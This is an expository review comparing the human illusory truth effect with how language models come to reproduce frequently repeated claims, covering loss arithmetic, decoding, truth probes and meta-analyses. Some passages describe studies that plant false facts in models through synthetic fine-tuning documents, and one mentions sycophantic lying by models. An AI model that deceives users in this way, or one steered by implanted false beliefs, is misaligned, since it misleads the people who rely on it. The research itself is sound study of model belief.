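# Repetition, fluency and truth judgments in humans and trained language models

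## What it means for a person or a model to treat a claim as true

People tend to rate a claim as truer if they have encountered it before. Psychologists have measured this tendency, called the illusory truth effect, since 1977. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show a pattern that looks related. The more often a fact occurs in a model's training text, the more reliably the model reproduces it. Much of that text comes from the web, which repeats many falsehoods, so it matters whether the two patterns are the same kind of thing. If a false claim is repeated often in the training text, the model may come to treat it as true, or may only become able to reproduce it.

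In the 1977 experiment that first showed the illusory truth effect, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino presented American college students with the claim that basketball became an Olympic discipline in 1925. The claim is false, as basketball joined the Olympic programme at the 1936 Berlin Games. It suited the experiment because it sounds plausible and hardly anyone knows the date offhand.

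### The experiment with people

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, describe the usual experiment. In the exposure phase, participants read a list of statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. Some experimenters ask for a truth judgment at this point, while others set an unrelated task or just let people read. In the test phase, which follows immediately or after a delay that can last weeks, participants rate the truth of a mix of old and new statements, for instance on a scale from 1 to 7. The effect is the mean rating of the repeated statements minus the mean rating of the new ones. It is small on average (a standardised difference of 0.37 across 182 studies), and psychologists mostly attribute it to processing fluency, the felt ease of taking in something familiar.

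The result is odd because, as Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) stress in *The Trajectory of Truth*, repetition alone supplies no new evidence. A student who reads the basketball sentence twice on an experimenter's list learns nothing more about basketball, so if the student's rating rises, something other than evidence raised it.

The design also means that the effect concerns judgments of truth. Participants aren't asked to recall facts, such as the year basketball became an Olympic sport, and they can remember a sentence perfectly well and still rate it false.

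### How a language model learns from text

A language model takes a text, called the context, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. After "Basketball became an Olympic discipline in", a good model spreads most of the probability over years and gives almost none to "banana". To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and computes the probabilities again.

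The probabilities come from training, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe in *Speech and Language Processing*. Developers run the model over a vast body of text, and at each position the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.01 gives 4.6. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computations, to reduce the loss. During this process, the right answer is always the token that the writer of the text used, and nobody marks any sentence as true or false.

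This is pretraining, the first and longest stage. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) report pretraining their largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, then continuing with about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected text. Across the project, about 10 trillion pretraining tokens are synthetic, meaning that software produced them for training. How often a claim occurs in training therefore depends on the developers' choices as well as on the web.

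Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. To make a chatbot, developers use example instructions with suitable responses, and then usually add a stage in which the model's answers are scored and its weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. A prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the finished model. It affects the answer only as context and does not change the weights.

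### Frequency matching

Suppose that the question "In which year did basketball become an Olympic sport?" occurs 100 times in a pretraining corpus. The wrong date has spread further than the right one, so that "1925" follows 70 times and "1936" follows 30 times. For simplicity, treat each year as one token, and let the model give probability *p* to 1925 and 1 − *p* to 1936. Its average loss on this question is

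$$L(p) = -0.7 \ln p - 0.3 \ln (1-p).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/*p* = 0.3/(1 − *p*), so the loss is lowest at *p* = 0.7, where the model's probabilities exactly match the shares in the text. The loss there is 0.61, compared with 0.69 at *p* = 0.5 and 1.39 at *p* = 0.99. It is so high at 0.99 because each of the 30 occurrences of "1936" then has a loss of 4.6.

The result holds for any number of competing answers. In a large corpus, the same context recurs with different continuations, and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models*, uses this to split the loss into two parts. One is the entropy of the text, which measures how much the continuations vary and which no model can remove (0.61 in the basketball case). The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each continuation's share in the text and the model's probabilities,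 which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Training therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards the shares, a behaviour known as frequency matching.

The formula does not refer to the Olympics, so if the counts were swapped, the model would give 0.7 to 1936. Language models are sometimes said to come out of pretraining well calibrated, meaning that about 70 per cent of the answers to which they give a probability of 70 per cent are right. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) derives this from the same loss, on the necessary condition that the training data are representative of the task. The imagined corpus does not meet that condition, and a model that fits it perfectly gives 0.7 to a wrong date.

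In this picture, repeating the false date raises its best probability. If the occurrences of "1925" double from 70 to 140 while "1936" stays at 30, the best probability for 1925 becomes 140/170, or about 0.82. Doubling again gives about 0.90. To reach 0.99, the false date would have to occur 2,970 times. Each doubling of the count doubles the odds but raises the probability by a smaller amount.

Whether anyone would notice depends on how the program turns probabilities into words. In greedy decoding, it always picks the most likely token. With counts of 70 and 30, the model answers "1925" every time, both before and after the doubling, so a test of its answers shows no effect of repetition. Near the halfway point, however, raising the count of "1925" from 29 to 31 moves the probability by less than two percentage points but flips the answer from always right to always wrong. In random sampling,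 the program draws each token in proportion to its probability, so it would answer "1925" about seven times in ten. Most chatbots sample, often at a lower "temperature", which favours likely tokens. A temperature of 0.5 raises a probability of 0.70 to 0.84. The same model with the same weights can therefore give the false date 70, 84 or 100 per cent of the time, depending on the decoding method and temperature.

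Real training differs from this arithmetic in two large ways. First, models generalise across texts. Exact questions seldom recur a hundred times, and the claim appears in differently worded match reports, quiz sheets and forum posts. Second, the surrounding text carries information. If all 30 occurrences of "1936" are in encyclopaedias and all 70 of "1925" are in fan forums, a model that picks up the difference in style can give 1936 after encyclopaedic wording and 1925 after forum wording, which reduces its loss from 0.61 to almost nothing. Training favours any cue that separates the two, so a soberly worded question might get the right answer even though the wrong one is more common overall. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a similar proposal by Joshi and colleagues, that models group the kinds of writer in their pretraining text into truthful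 and untruthful ones. Frequency matching is still a useful baseline, and Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, uses it as the null hypothesis for models trained on contradictory answers.

The other departure comes from later training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) accept that base models, which have only been pretrained, may replicate factual errors in their corpora. They add that later training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Later training also disturbs the match between probabilities and frequencies. They reprint measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But later training does not always worsen calibration. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*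 (2025) reports that fine-tuning on examples followed by reinforcement learning improved calibration, while either one alone damaged it. A chatbot's answer of "1936" may therefore come from its pretraining text or from a developer's later correction, and a reader cannot tell which from the answer alone.

### Where a claim can be repeated

Experimenters can repeat a claim in a model's pretraining text, fine-tuning text or prompt, and the choice changes what they are studying.

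In pretraining, exposures to a claim are scattered among trillions of tokens, in many wordings and alongside contrary claims. Models acquire most of their knowledge this way, but pretraining is also the hardest setting to study experimentally. Researchers can build the corpus themselves for small models, but for large ones they mostly count a claim's occurrences after training.

Fine-tuning gives researchers more control but is less realistic. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught a model one false fact at a time with 40,000 generated documents (news articles, textbook passages, academic papers) that all took the fact for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Half of the documents therefore assumed the false fact, a much larger share than any one myth takes up in a person's reading.

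Repeating a statement in the prompt is, on the surface, the closest match to the psychologists' procedure. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) had models scroll through five simulated news feeds of four posts each, with one statement recurring in every feed, and then rate that statement and three new ones. But the five copies were still in the context when the model produced its rating, whereas a human participant in the test phase has only memory. A human exposure also leaves a trace for weeks, while the model's is lost when the conversation ends unless the developers add some form of storage.

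A claim in the prompt also has a visible source. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in a marked field of the prompt. They found that when an unmodified model went along with one, it almost always named the prompt as its source. That looks more like following a document than believing something about the world. The model has no such field to cite for a claim it learned in training.

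### Ways of reading off the result

After the exposures, researchers can test whether the model now treats the claim as true by asking it to rate the claim's truth, which is the measure closest to the one used with people. Griffin and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, used a scale from 1, "definitely false", to 6, "definitely true". A higher rating may not reflect a change in judged truth, though, because people and models may rate familiar material higher on any attribute, a pattern that psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Griffin and colleagues therefore compared truth with other attributes, and Bouleimen and colleagues also collected ratings of importance, interest and sentiment. If repetition raised the basketball claim's ratings on all of these attributes, including truth, it would be hard to conclude that the model had changed its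 view about 1925.

Asking a model a question and scoring its answer takes less work, and a computer can do it for thousands of facts. Most of what researchers know about frequency and model knowledge comes from this measure. It records what the model produces for one wording under one decoding rule, with the thresholds described above.

Instead of asking a model a question, researchers can compute the probability it assigns to the whole statement, usually as surprisal, the negative logarithm of that probability. This measure detects small changes that don't show up in the model's answers, but it is also affected by things unrelated to truth. Longer sentences and odd phrasing are less probable, for example, and an article that debunks the basketball myth has to state it, which may make the myth's wording more probable. Krestnikov points out that comparing a true statement with a single false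 one can also mislead, because if the wrong answers in the corpus are split over ten different years, the right year is more probable than any one of them even in a model that only copies frequencies.

The most demanding approach looks beyond the claim itself, and one version tests whether the model uses the claim in reasoning. Slocum and colleagues taught a model that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F (the usual figure is 350), then asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. For the basketball claim, a similar test would ask how many Summer Games up to 1960 included a basketball tournament. The answer is five if basketball became an Olympic sport in 1936, but seven if it became one in 1925, because the 1928 and 1932 Games would also count.

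The other version uses the model's internal activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to its prediction. Researchers record these for many statements known to be true or false and fit a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to separate the two groups. They then apply the probe to the claim. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes a sentence. They ask that a belief-like representation be accurate, coherent (a claim and its negation should not both be represented as true), uniform across topics, and used by the model in producing its output.

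Existing probes only partly meet these demands. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes sorted plain statements almost perfectly from the fourth layer onwards, but in early layers they reversed true and false when the statements contained a "not". In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes carried over well between several kinds of truth but missed sycophantic lying, where a model says what the user would like to hear. Training on all the kinds together fixed most of this problem. A probe reading is therefore evidence about the basketball claim only after the probe has been checked on statements of a similar form.

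### Recall and endorsement

These measures can disagree because factual recall differs from endorsement. Factual recall means producing the answer that the training text associates with a question. Endorsement means treating a claim as true across tasks, by asserting it, reasoning from it, and keeping it when challenged. Slocum and colleagues make nearly the same distinction when they ask whether a model merely parrots a planted fact. They check whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, maintains it under scrutiny and argument, and represents it internally in a way that resembles genuine knowledge.

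Some philosophers and computer scientists would object to the word "true" here, because they think a model that only predicts sequences does not know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth about many things, and a model could likewise track truth because doing so helps it predict. Whether any model does so needs to be investigated. *Are language models rational?* (2024) adds a stricter point, that a belief is the kind of state that is defective if false, and that an internal state can represent the world without being subject to that standard. Endorsement, as defined above, avoids most of this dispute because it is a pattern of behaviour that one can test for. It leaves open whether a belief underlies that behaviour.

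A single model can treat a claim as true in one task and as false in another. One model that Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned had learned the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used this law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the claim as false when asked to find the mistake in a text that stated it. On a test made up only of physics problems, the model would have seemed to accept the planted claim fully.

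Two models might both answer "1925" to the basketball question. The first has learned to associate the question with that year from quiz sheets, but doesn't use the claim for anything else. When asked how many tournaments there were up to 1960, it says five. The second says seven, keeps to 1925 when a user objects, and invents an explanation for the missing tournaments. Both models get full marks on a recall test. More exposure to the claim can raise either model's score, since frequency matching predicts a rise whether or not the model uses the claim for anything else.

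Measuring a model's confidence in a claim more precisely is not enough to predict whether that confidence will hold when the claim is challenged. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs propositions to which a model assigns nearly the same belief probability and finds that they still differ considerably in stability.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A model that answers "1936" under greedy decoding may hold 1925 at a probability just below one half, and may still give the false sentence a high truth rating when shown it. Psychologists use this rating test with people. Slocum and colleagues note that earlier work on planting facts in models relied mainly on direct recall and simple logical implications. Rising curves from the two fields can therefore look like the same finding even when one plots judgments of truth and the other plots correct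 reproductions.

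## What repetition does to people's truth ratings

### The 1977 experiment

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave the students statements on politics, sport, the arts and other subjects, including the claim about Olympic basketball. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, quote two more of the statements: that lithium is the lightest of all metals, which is true, and that the capybara is the largest of the marsupials, which is false because the capybara is a rodent.

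The students read a list of 60 statements and rated how certain they were that each was true or false. They rated two more lists at two-week intervals. Some statements appeared on all three lists and others on only one.

Ratings of the recurring statements rose over the sessions, for true and false statements alike. Ratings of the one-off statements, which served as a control, did not change, so the students had not simply started rating everything higher. Looking up the answers between sessions can't explain the rise either, because a student who had looked up the capybara claim would have rated it lower.

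Hasher and her colleagues had the students judge truth at every session, including the first, and left two weeks between sessions. Most later experimenters test people within a single session and give them some other task during the exposure phase. Both the time between exposures and the task during the first one influence the size of the effect.

### How large the effect is

Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.37 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44) across 366 measurements from 182 studies, with 31,184 participants in all. They excluded experiments that showed a statement more than once before the test, so the figure describes the effect of a single earlier exposure.

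The figure is a value of *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation *s* of the ratings:

$$g \approx \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{repeated}} - \bar{x}_{\text{new}}}{s}$$

The full formula adds a small correction for sample size. Dividing by *s* lets researchers combine results from a six-point scale and a 100-point slider, but it hides how far the ratings moved. Multiplying *g* by the standard deviation gives the change in scale points. In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, participants' average ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.65 on a six-point scale, so a *g* of 0.37 would be a rise of about 0.24 points. While preparing their longitudinal study, Henderson and colleagues looked at 17 recent experiments with six- or seven-point scales and found raw differences between 0.13 and 1.30 points, with a mean of 0.45. That mean is not corrected for publication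 bias. A typical effect is therefore a quarter to a half of one step on the scale, which would leave most people who were unsure about the basketball claim still unsure.

The effect is small but common. In the longitudinal study, 85 per cent of 567 British adults gave repeated statements a higher average truth rating than new ones. If repetition had no effect, about half would have.

There are good reasons to suspect that the published record exaggerates the effect. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (Henderson, Westwood and Simons, 2021) catalogued 181 studies. Of the 129 that reported an overall test, 124 (96 per cent) reported finding the effect. Even if the effect is real, that success rate would require the studies to have had, on average, a 96 per cent chance of detecting it (their statistical power). Estimates of power for psychology as a whole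 are below 50 per cent, and some of these studies had as few as 12 participants. The proportion of positive results was about as high among the unpublished studies in the catalogue, so journals' preferences may not be the whole explanation, and researchers may also choose which of their own results to write up.

Ye and colleagues found a further sign of bias by comparing small studies with large ones. Chance pushes the results of small studies further from the true value in both directions. If the disappointing results are missing, the remaining small studies will show larger effects on average than the large ones, as they do in this literature. To correct for this, Ye and colleagues modelled how the effect size changes with a study's sampling error and estimated the effect at zero sampling error, which gave the figure of 0.37. A 2010 meta-analysis without this correction had put the effect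 at about 0.5.

The corrected figure is still approximate. Standard deviations were missing for 136 of the 366 effects, and the estimate ranges from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on how the missing values are filled in. The correction is also less accurate when results vary as much between studies as they do here. The three researchers who produced the systematic map had planned their own meta-analysis, but gave it up because so many papers left out the numbers it needed.

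The evidence that the effect exists is stronger than the evidence for its average size. The longitudinal study found the effect at every delay it tested. It was a Registered Report, which means a journal reviewed and accepted the plan before anyone collected the data, so a null result would have been published too. In one recent count, only 44 per cent of Registered Reports across psychology had positive results.

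### What further repetitions add

People may encounter a claim dozens of times outside the laboratory, but 85 per cent of the studies in the systematic map showed each statement only once before the test. Hassan and Barber had participants rate how interesting they found a series of trivia statements, which appeared up to 9 times each in the first experiment and up to 27 times in the second. A week later, the participants rated the truth of these statements and of new ones, from 1 ("not truthful") to 6 ("very truthful"). The average ratings were as follows:

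| Earlier exposures | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (51 people) | 3.76 | 4.27 | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.49 | 4.69 | – | – |
| Experiment 2 (57 people) | 3.64 | 4.26 | – | – | – | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

Truth ratings rise most when a person encounters a claim for the second time. One earlier exposure added 0.51 points in one experiment and 0.62 in the other. The next eight exposures together added 0.42 and 0.52, and the 18 after that added only 0.09.

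Hassan and Barber describe the relationship between repetition and truth ratings as logarithmic. For each participant, they correlated the ratings with the number of exposures and with its logarithm, after adding 1 to every count because zero has no logarithm. The ratings correlated more strongly with the logarithm in both experiments, with mean correlations of 0.52 versus 0.46 in the first and 0.56 versus 0.47 in the second.

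This comparison counts against a straight line, but other curves that flatten out could fit as well as a logarithmic one or better. A logarithmic curve fitted to the five averages of the second experiment rises by about 0.23 points each time the count (plus 1) doubles. It predicts a gain of 0.23 from the first exposure, but the actual gain was 0.62. From 9 exposures to 27, it predicts a gain of 0.34, but the actual gain was 0.09. The ratings therefore rise faster at the start than the fitted curve and level off sooner. Hassan and Barber note that the ratings seem to approach a ceiling after nine exposures, and they found no significant differences beyond that point.

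Frequency matching in language models also produces smaller gains with each repetition, but only because the corpus contains competing answers. If "1936" never appeared in the corpus, the best probability for "1925" would be 1 after a single occurrence. Hassan and Barber's participants saw no competing claims, yet their average rating stayed more than a point below the top of the scale.

The two experiments were small. Hassan and Barber used only true statements, partly because they did not want to leave anyone with false beliefs. Applying the curve to false statements therefore relies on the finding, made in 1977 and in later studies, that repetition raises truth ratings about equally for true and false statements.

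Who repeats a claim also matters. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback, who had people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The interview contained the sentence "microcredits reduced poverty in emerging nations" one, three, five or seven times. In Koch and Zerback's statistical model, repetition made the sentence more believable, but it also made readers suspect an attempt at persuasion and trust the speaker less, which lowered belief. Hassan and Barber suggest that their own results apply to Donald Trump's claim, made 86 times, that construction of the wall on the Mexican border had already begun. However, their trivia statements had no speaker with something to gain, so their experiments were unlikely to show the resistance that Koch and Zerback found.

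### How long the effect lasts

In their longitudinal study, Henderson and colleagues tested the same people at four delays. In the exposure phase, participants sorted 64 statements by topic, including the true statement that the area between the eyebrows is called the glabella. They then took four tests: immediately afterwards, a day later, a week later and a month later. In each test, they rated the truth of 16 of these statements and 16 new ones, mixed together, on a seven-point scale. Each statement appeared in only one test.

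Repeated statements scored 0.68 points higher than new ones in the immediate test, 0.39 higher after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. The average for new statements stayed between 4.12 and 4.14, so the gap shrank almost entirely because the average for repeated statements fell from 4.80 to 4.28. About a fifth of the initial effect remained a month after a single reading.

The pooled studies don't show such a steady decline. Ye and colleagues' averages are 0.46 with no delay, 0.33 for a test later the same day, 0.36 for delays of up to a week and 0.25 for longer ones. But studies with long and short delays also differ in their materials and exposure tasks. Henderson and colleagues held these constant, so their result is the better guide to how the effect fades, though their exact figures may not carry over to other experiments. Hassan and Barber still found a gain of 0.51 to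 0.62 points from a single exposure a week earlier, on a slightly shorter scale.

### Which claims gain

Ye and colleagues also calculated the average effect for different kinds of statement and procedure. The table gives a selection.

| Condition | *g* | 95% interval | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements, such as trivia | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
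| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.73 | 12 |
| Repeated word for word | 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.44 | 350 |
| Repeated in other words | 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.91 | 16 |
| True statements | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.56 | 83 |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.42 | 81 |
| Exposure phase: reading or listening | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
| Exposure phase: unrelated task | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
| Exposure phase: judging truth | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
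| No cue about truth | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
| Cue that the statement is true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 | 33 |
| Cue that the statement is false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 40 |

These averages are not adjusted for other differences between the studies. Studies of headlines, for example, may also differ from studies of trivia in their delays or exposure tasks. Ye and colleagues therefore ran a separate regression that compares the groups while holding the other recorded conditions constant.

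The gap between headlines and plain statements is still statistically significant in that regression, but only narrowly (*p* = 0.038). Ye and colleagues suggest that the materials may explain it. Researchers usually pick trivia that people can't judge, whereas many headline studies used real or fake news without checking that it was ambiguous. The look of a social media post may also make readers more wary.

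Repetition raises people's truth ratings of both true and false statements, and the increase does not differ significantly between the two once the regression adjusts for other conditions. Repetition therefore does not help people tell true statements from false ones.

The regression also does not show a difference between exact and reworded repetition. The high figure for rewording comes from only 16 effects, too few to show that rewording strengthens the effect, but it suggests that the effect does not depend on seeing the same words twice. This is useful for a comparison with language models, because most claims appear in many wordings in their training text.

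### Implausible and unwelcome claims

Psychologists long assumed that repetition affects only claims whose truth people are unsure about. In one early test, people rated absurd statements, such as "The Earth is a perfect square", as equally false whether or not they had seen them before. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) argued in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements* that such a result could hide a real effect of repetition.

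They made the argument with a simulation. Each simulated person has a sense of how true a statement is, which varies randomly around the statement's plausibility, and answers "true" when that sense exceeds 0.5. Repetition raises this sense by the same amount for every statement. If the standard deviation is 0.5 and the boost is 0.2, repetition raises the share of "true" answers from 50 per cent to about 66 per cent for a statement with a plausibility of 0.5, but only from 0.13 per cent to 0.47 per cent for one with a plausibility of −1. An ordinary experiment would miss the second change. Greedy decoding can hide a change in a language model's probabilities in the same way.

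Fazio and colleagues then asked 503 people to judge whether 80 statements, ranging from the absurd to the obvious, were true. Participants called 52 per cent of the repeated statements true, against 48 per cent of the new ones. The gain was largest for statements that about half the participants believed and shrank towards both extremes, as it does in the simulation with an equal boost. If repetition worked better on plausible claims, the peak should lie above 50 per cent. The estimated peak was at 53 per cent, with an interval from 49 to 59, so the data are consistent with an equal boost but don't rule out a modest advantage for plausible claims.

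A finer rating scale can detect a small effect of repetition even on very implausible statements. Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, took the 16 least plausible of these statements and showed each of 232 Americans half of them five times. The participants then rated all 16 on a scale from −50 ("definitely false") to +50 ("definitely true"). They still firmly rejected the repeated statements, which averaged −41.21, compared with −43.57 for new ones. This is a difference of 2.4 points on a 100-point range (*d* = 0.28, where *d* is a standardised difference like *g*).

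Only 53 per cent of the participants rated the repeated statements higher on average, while 19 per cent gave both sets exactly the same average and 28 per cent rated the repeated statements lower. Lacassagne and colleagues wonder whether some people treat the ease of reading an absurd claim as a sign that it is false. That is possible, but each average came from only eight statements, so chance alone would lead a fair number of people to rate the repeated ones lower.

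People may also resist a claim because it conflicts with their convictions. Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, tested this in two online experiments in the United States. Participants saw claims typical of climate scientists and of climate sceptics, each for eight seconds. After a 15-minute break, they rated these claims and new ones on a six-point scale. The main analyses covered only people who accepted climate science, 47 in the first experiment and 110 in the second.

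One exposure raised these people's average rating of the sceptical claims from 2.88 to 3.36 in the first experiment and from 3.02 to 3.65 in the second, where the average passed the midpoint of 3.5. Their convictions still affected their ratings, since they rated new claims from the scientists' side 0.70 and 0.85 points higher than new sceptical ones. But in both experiments, one exposure raised the ratings of sceptical claims by about seven-tenths of that gap.

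The scientists' claims also gained from repetition, by 0.73 and 0.74 points. The difference in gain between the two kinds of claim was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval in the first experiment ran from −0.17 to 0.67, so people's convictions could still reduce the effect of repetition somewhat. Half of the sceptical claims in that experiment were objectively true, and the claims were not attributed to any source. The experiments show that repetition can shift ratings of unwelcome claims within 15 minutes, but they didn't test the effect of months of partisan news coverage.

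### What weakens or reverses the effect

Judging truth during the exposure phase nearly removes the effect of repetition. The average effect in such studies is 0.10, with an interval that includes zero. In the adjusted comparison, the effect is 0.32 smaller than after an unrelated task and 0.46 smaller than after plain reading or listening.

Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, show the contrast in two large experiments with nearly identical procedures. In the first, 527 people read 60 statements about invented brands. Some statements were labelled "Advertising", some were labelled "Study", meaning the result of a scientific test, and some had no label. After about a minute of arithmetic, participants rated the truth of these statements and 60 new ones, and they gave the repeated statements higher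 ratings. Neither the labels nor raising the share of advertising from 20 to 60 per cent made a significant difference.

In the second experiment, another 519 people also rated the truth of each statement when they first saw it. This time, truth ratings in the test phase did not differ significantly between repeated and new statements. Statements labelled as advertising now scored slightly lower than the other repeated ones.

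Bell and colleagues considered two explanations. One is that people who judge a list carefully might learn how trustworthy it is overall, and later treat having seen a statement before as a good or bad sign accordingly. Repeated statements should then have been rated less true in the group that saw mostly advertising, but they weren't. The results fit better with the other explanation, that people store a verdict with each statement and sometimes retrieve it later. Participants were not randomly assigned to reading or judging, because the two tasks took place in separate experiments. However, other researchers have compared exposure tasks directly and found the same contrast.

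Judging a claim's truth at first exposure protects people from the effect only temporarily. In an earlier experiment by Nadarevic and Erdfelder, which Bell and colleagues cite, people who had done so showed no effect after ten minutes but a clear one after a week. Ye and colleagues put the turning point at about two days. The students in the 1977 experiment also judged every statement at first sight, but two weeks passed before they saw any of them again, which explains how the experiment could still find an effect. The effect therefore shrinks over time if people only read or sort the claims at first, but appears only later if they judge whether the claims are true.

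Telling people that a particular claim is false can reverse the effect of repetition. When participants receive such a cue during the exposure phase, the average effect is −0.18, meaning they rate repeated statements as less true than new ones. After adjustment, the effect is 0.66 lower than for uncued statements.

Ye and colleagues also separated the cues by type. They report values of −1.12 for feedback at the end of the exposure phase, −0.91 for immediate feedback, −0.73 for cues about an unreliable source, −0.57 for qualifiers such as "it is unlikely that", and 0.04 for labels. These values seem to be changes from the uncued effect of 0.43, because as effects they would average about −0.7, far below the −0.18 for all false cues together. If so, feedback at the end of the exposure phase turns the effect into roughly −0.7, while a label leaves it almost unchanged.

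This ranking is tentative because none of these types was tested with more than 16 effects, and immediate feedback had only two. The wording of a label may also matter. Ye and colleagues mention earlier work in which "disputed by a third-party fact-checker" had little impact but a plain "false" eliminated the effect. The source cues in their analysis could be equally blunt, such as a rule that every statement in a female voice is false. Bell and colleagues' "Advertising" label gave readers a reason for doubt without calling anything untrue, which may be why it had so little effect.

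General warnings that some of the statements are false, without saying which ones, made no reliable difference to the effect of repetition. The average effect was 0.34 with a warning before the exposure phase and 0.44 without one, a gap that was not significant after adjustment. It was 0.38 with a warning before the test phase and 0.37 without one.

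## Why repeated claims seem true to people

### Ease as a sign of truth

Processing fluency is the usual explanation of the illusory truth effect. Reading a sentence once makes it easier to read and understand the next time. The reader feels this ease without necessarily knowing where it comes from, and takes it as a sign that the sentence is true.

Stump, Wüstenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The face of illusory truth*, looked for physical signs that repeated statements are easier to process. They had 75 students sort statements by topic and then judge whether repeated and new statements were true, some after ten minutes and others after a week. Electrodes recorded activity in three facial muscles, including the one that draws the eyebrows together when people concentrate or are displeased. The students judged repeated statements faster and with a more relaxed brow. Both differences were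 smaller after a week, as was the tendency to believe repeated statements more than new ones. This fits the fluency account, in which statements seem truer when they are easier to process, but repetition has other effects, since students may also remember having seen a statement.

Experimenters can separate the effect of fluency from that of repetition by making statements easier to read without repeating them. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in different colours on a white background. Blue and red were easy to read, while green, yellow and light blue were harder. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true at chance level and the easier ones true more often.

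The difference was small (*d* = 0.13), about a third of the average effect of repetition. Perhaps colour only slightly changes how easy a statement is to read, or perhaps repetition also works in other ways. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, describe the later evidence on visual contrast as mixed. However, Hassan and Barber mention similar evidence from speech, where people rated statements as truer when the speech was easier to understand.

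*Reversing the Truth Effect* (Unkelbach, 2007) proposes that people learn to treat ease of processing as a sign of truth because, in their experience, claims that are easy to process tend to be true. If so, people who experience the reverse should learn to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. In one experiment, after a learning phase in which easy statements tended to be false, participants rated easy statements as less true. In another, participants learned to associate ease with falsehood from statements whose colour contrast made them easy or hard to read, then applied this to statements that were easy because they had seen them before.

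Later experiments only partly support this. The reversal was harder to teach through repetition than through colour, and a reversal learned from colour did not carry over to repetition. People may therefore tell the two kinds of ease apart and hold more firmly to the idea that familiar claims are true. But the reversal shows that ease does not automatically lead to belief. Unkelbach and Stahl (2009), in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, similarly argue that repetition automatically makes claims easier to process, but that people's interpretation and use of this ease are not automatic.

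### Links between ideas in memory

A claim's meaning plays little part in the fluency account. Unkelbach and Rom (2017) give it a larger role in *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*. In their theory, a statement activates what a person remembers about the things it mentions, and the person judges whether the statement is true by how much they remember and how well those memories fit together.

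*The illusory certainty* illustrates this with the claim that the California condor is the world's largest bird of prey. Someone who doesn't know whether this is true may still know that California has large birds of prey and that condors are large, and these memories support the claim. If the claim is about the California sparrow hawk instead, the person may remember just as much about the parts of the claim, but the parts no longer fit together.

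Repetition matters because reading a claim creates or strengthens links between the things it mentions. A student who reads that basketball became an Olympic discipline in 1925 connects basketball, the Olympics and that year. On the second reading, the connection is already there. Ye and colleagues add that the meaning has to stay the same. A sentence that mentions the same things but relates them in a way that is inconsistent with the first claim should not seem any truer.

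The two accounts can both be right, because well-connected ideas are also easier to process, but they make different predictions about contradictions. After reading that Osorno is in Chile, people should find "Osorno is in Peru" somewhat easier to process, because most of it is familiar. If ease alone determined how true a sentence seems, they would rate this sentence as truer than a new one. Unkelbach and Rom's theory predicts that they would rate it as less true, and Unkelbach and Rom found this result for statements that contradicted earlier ones.

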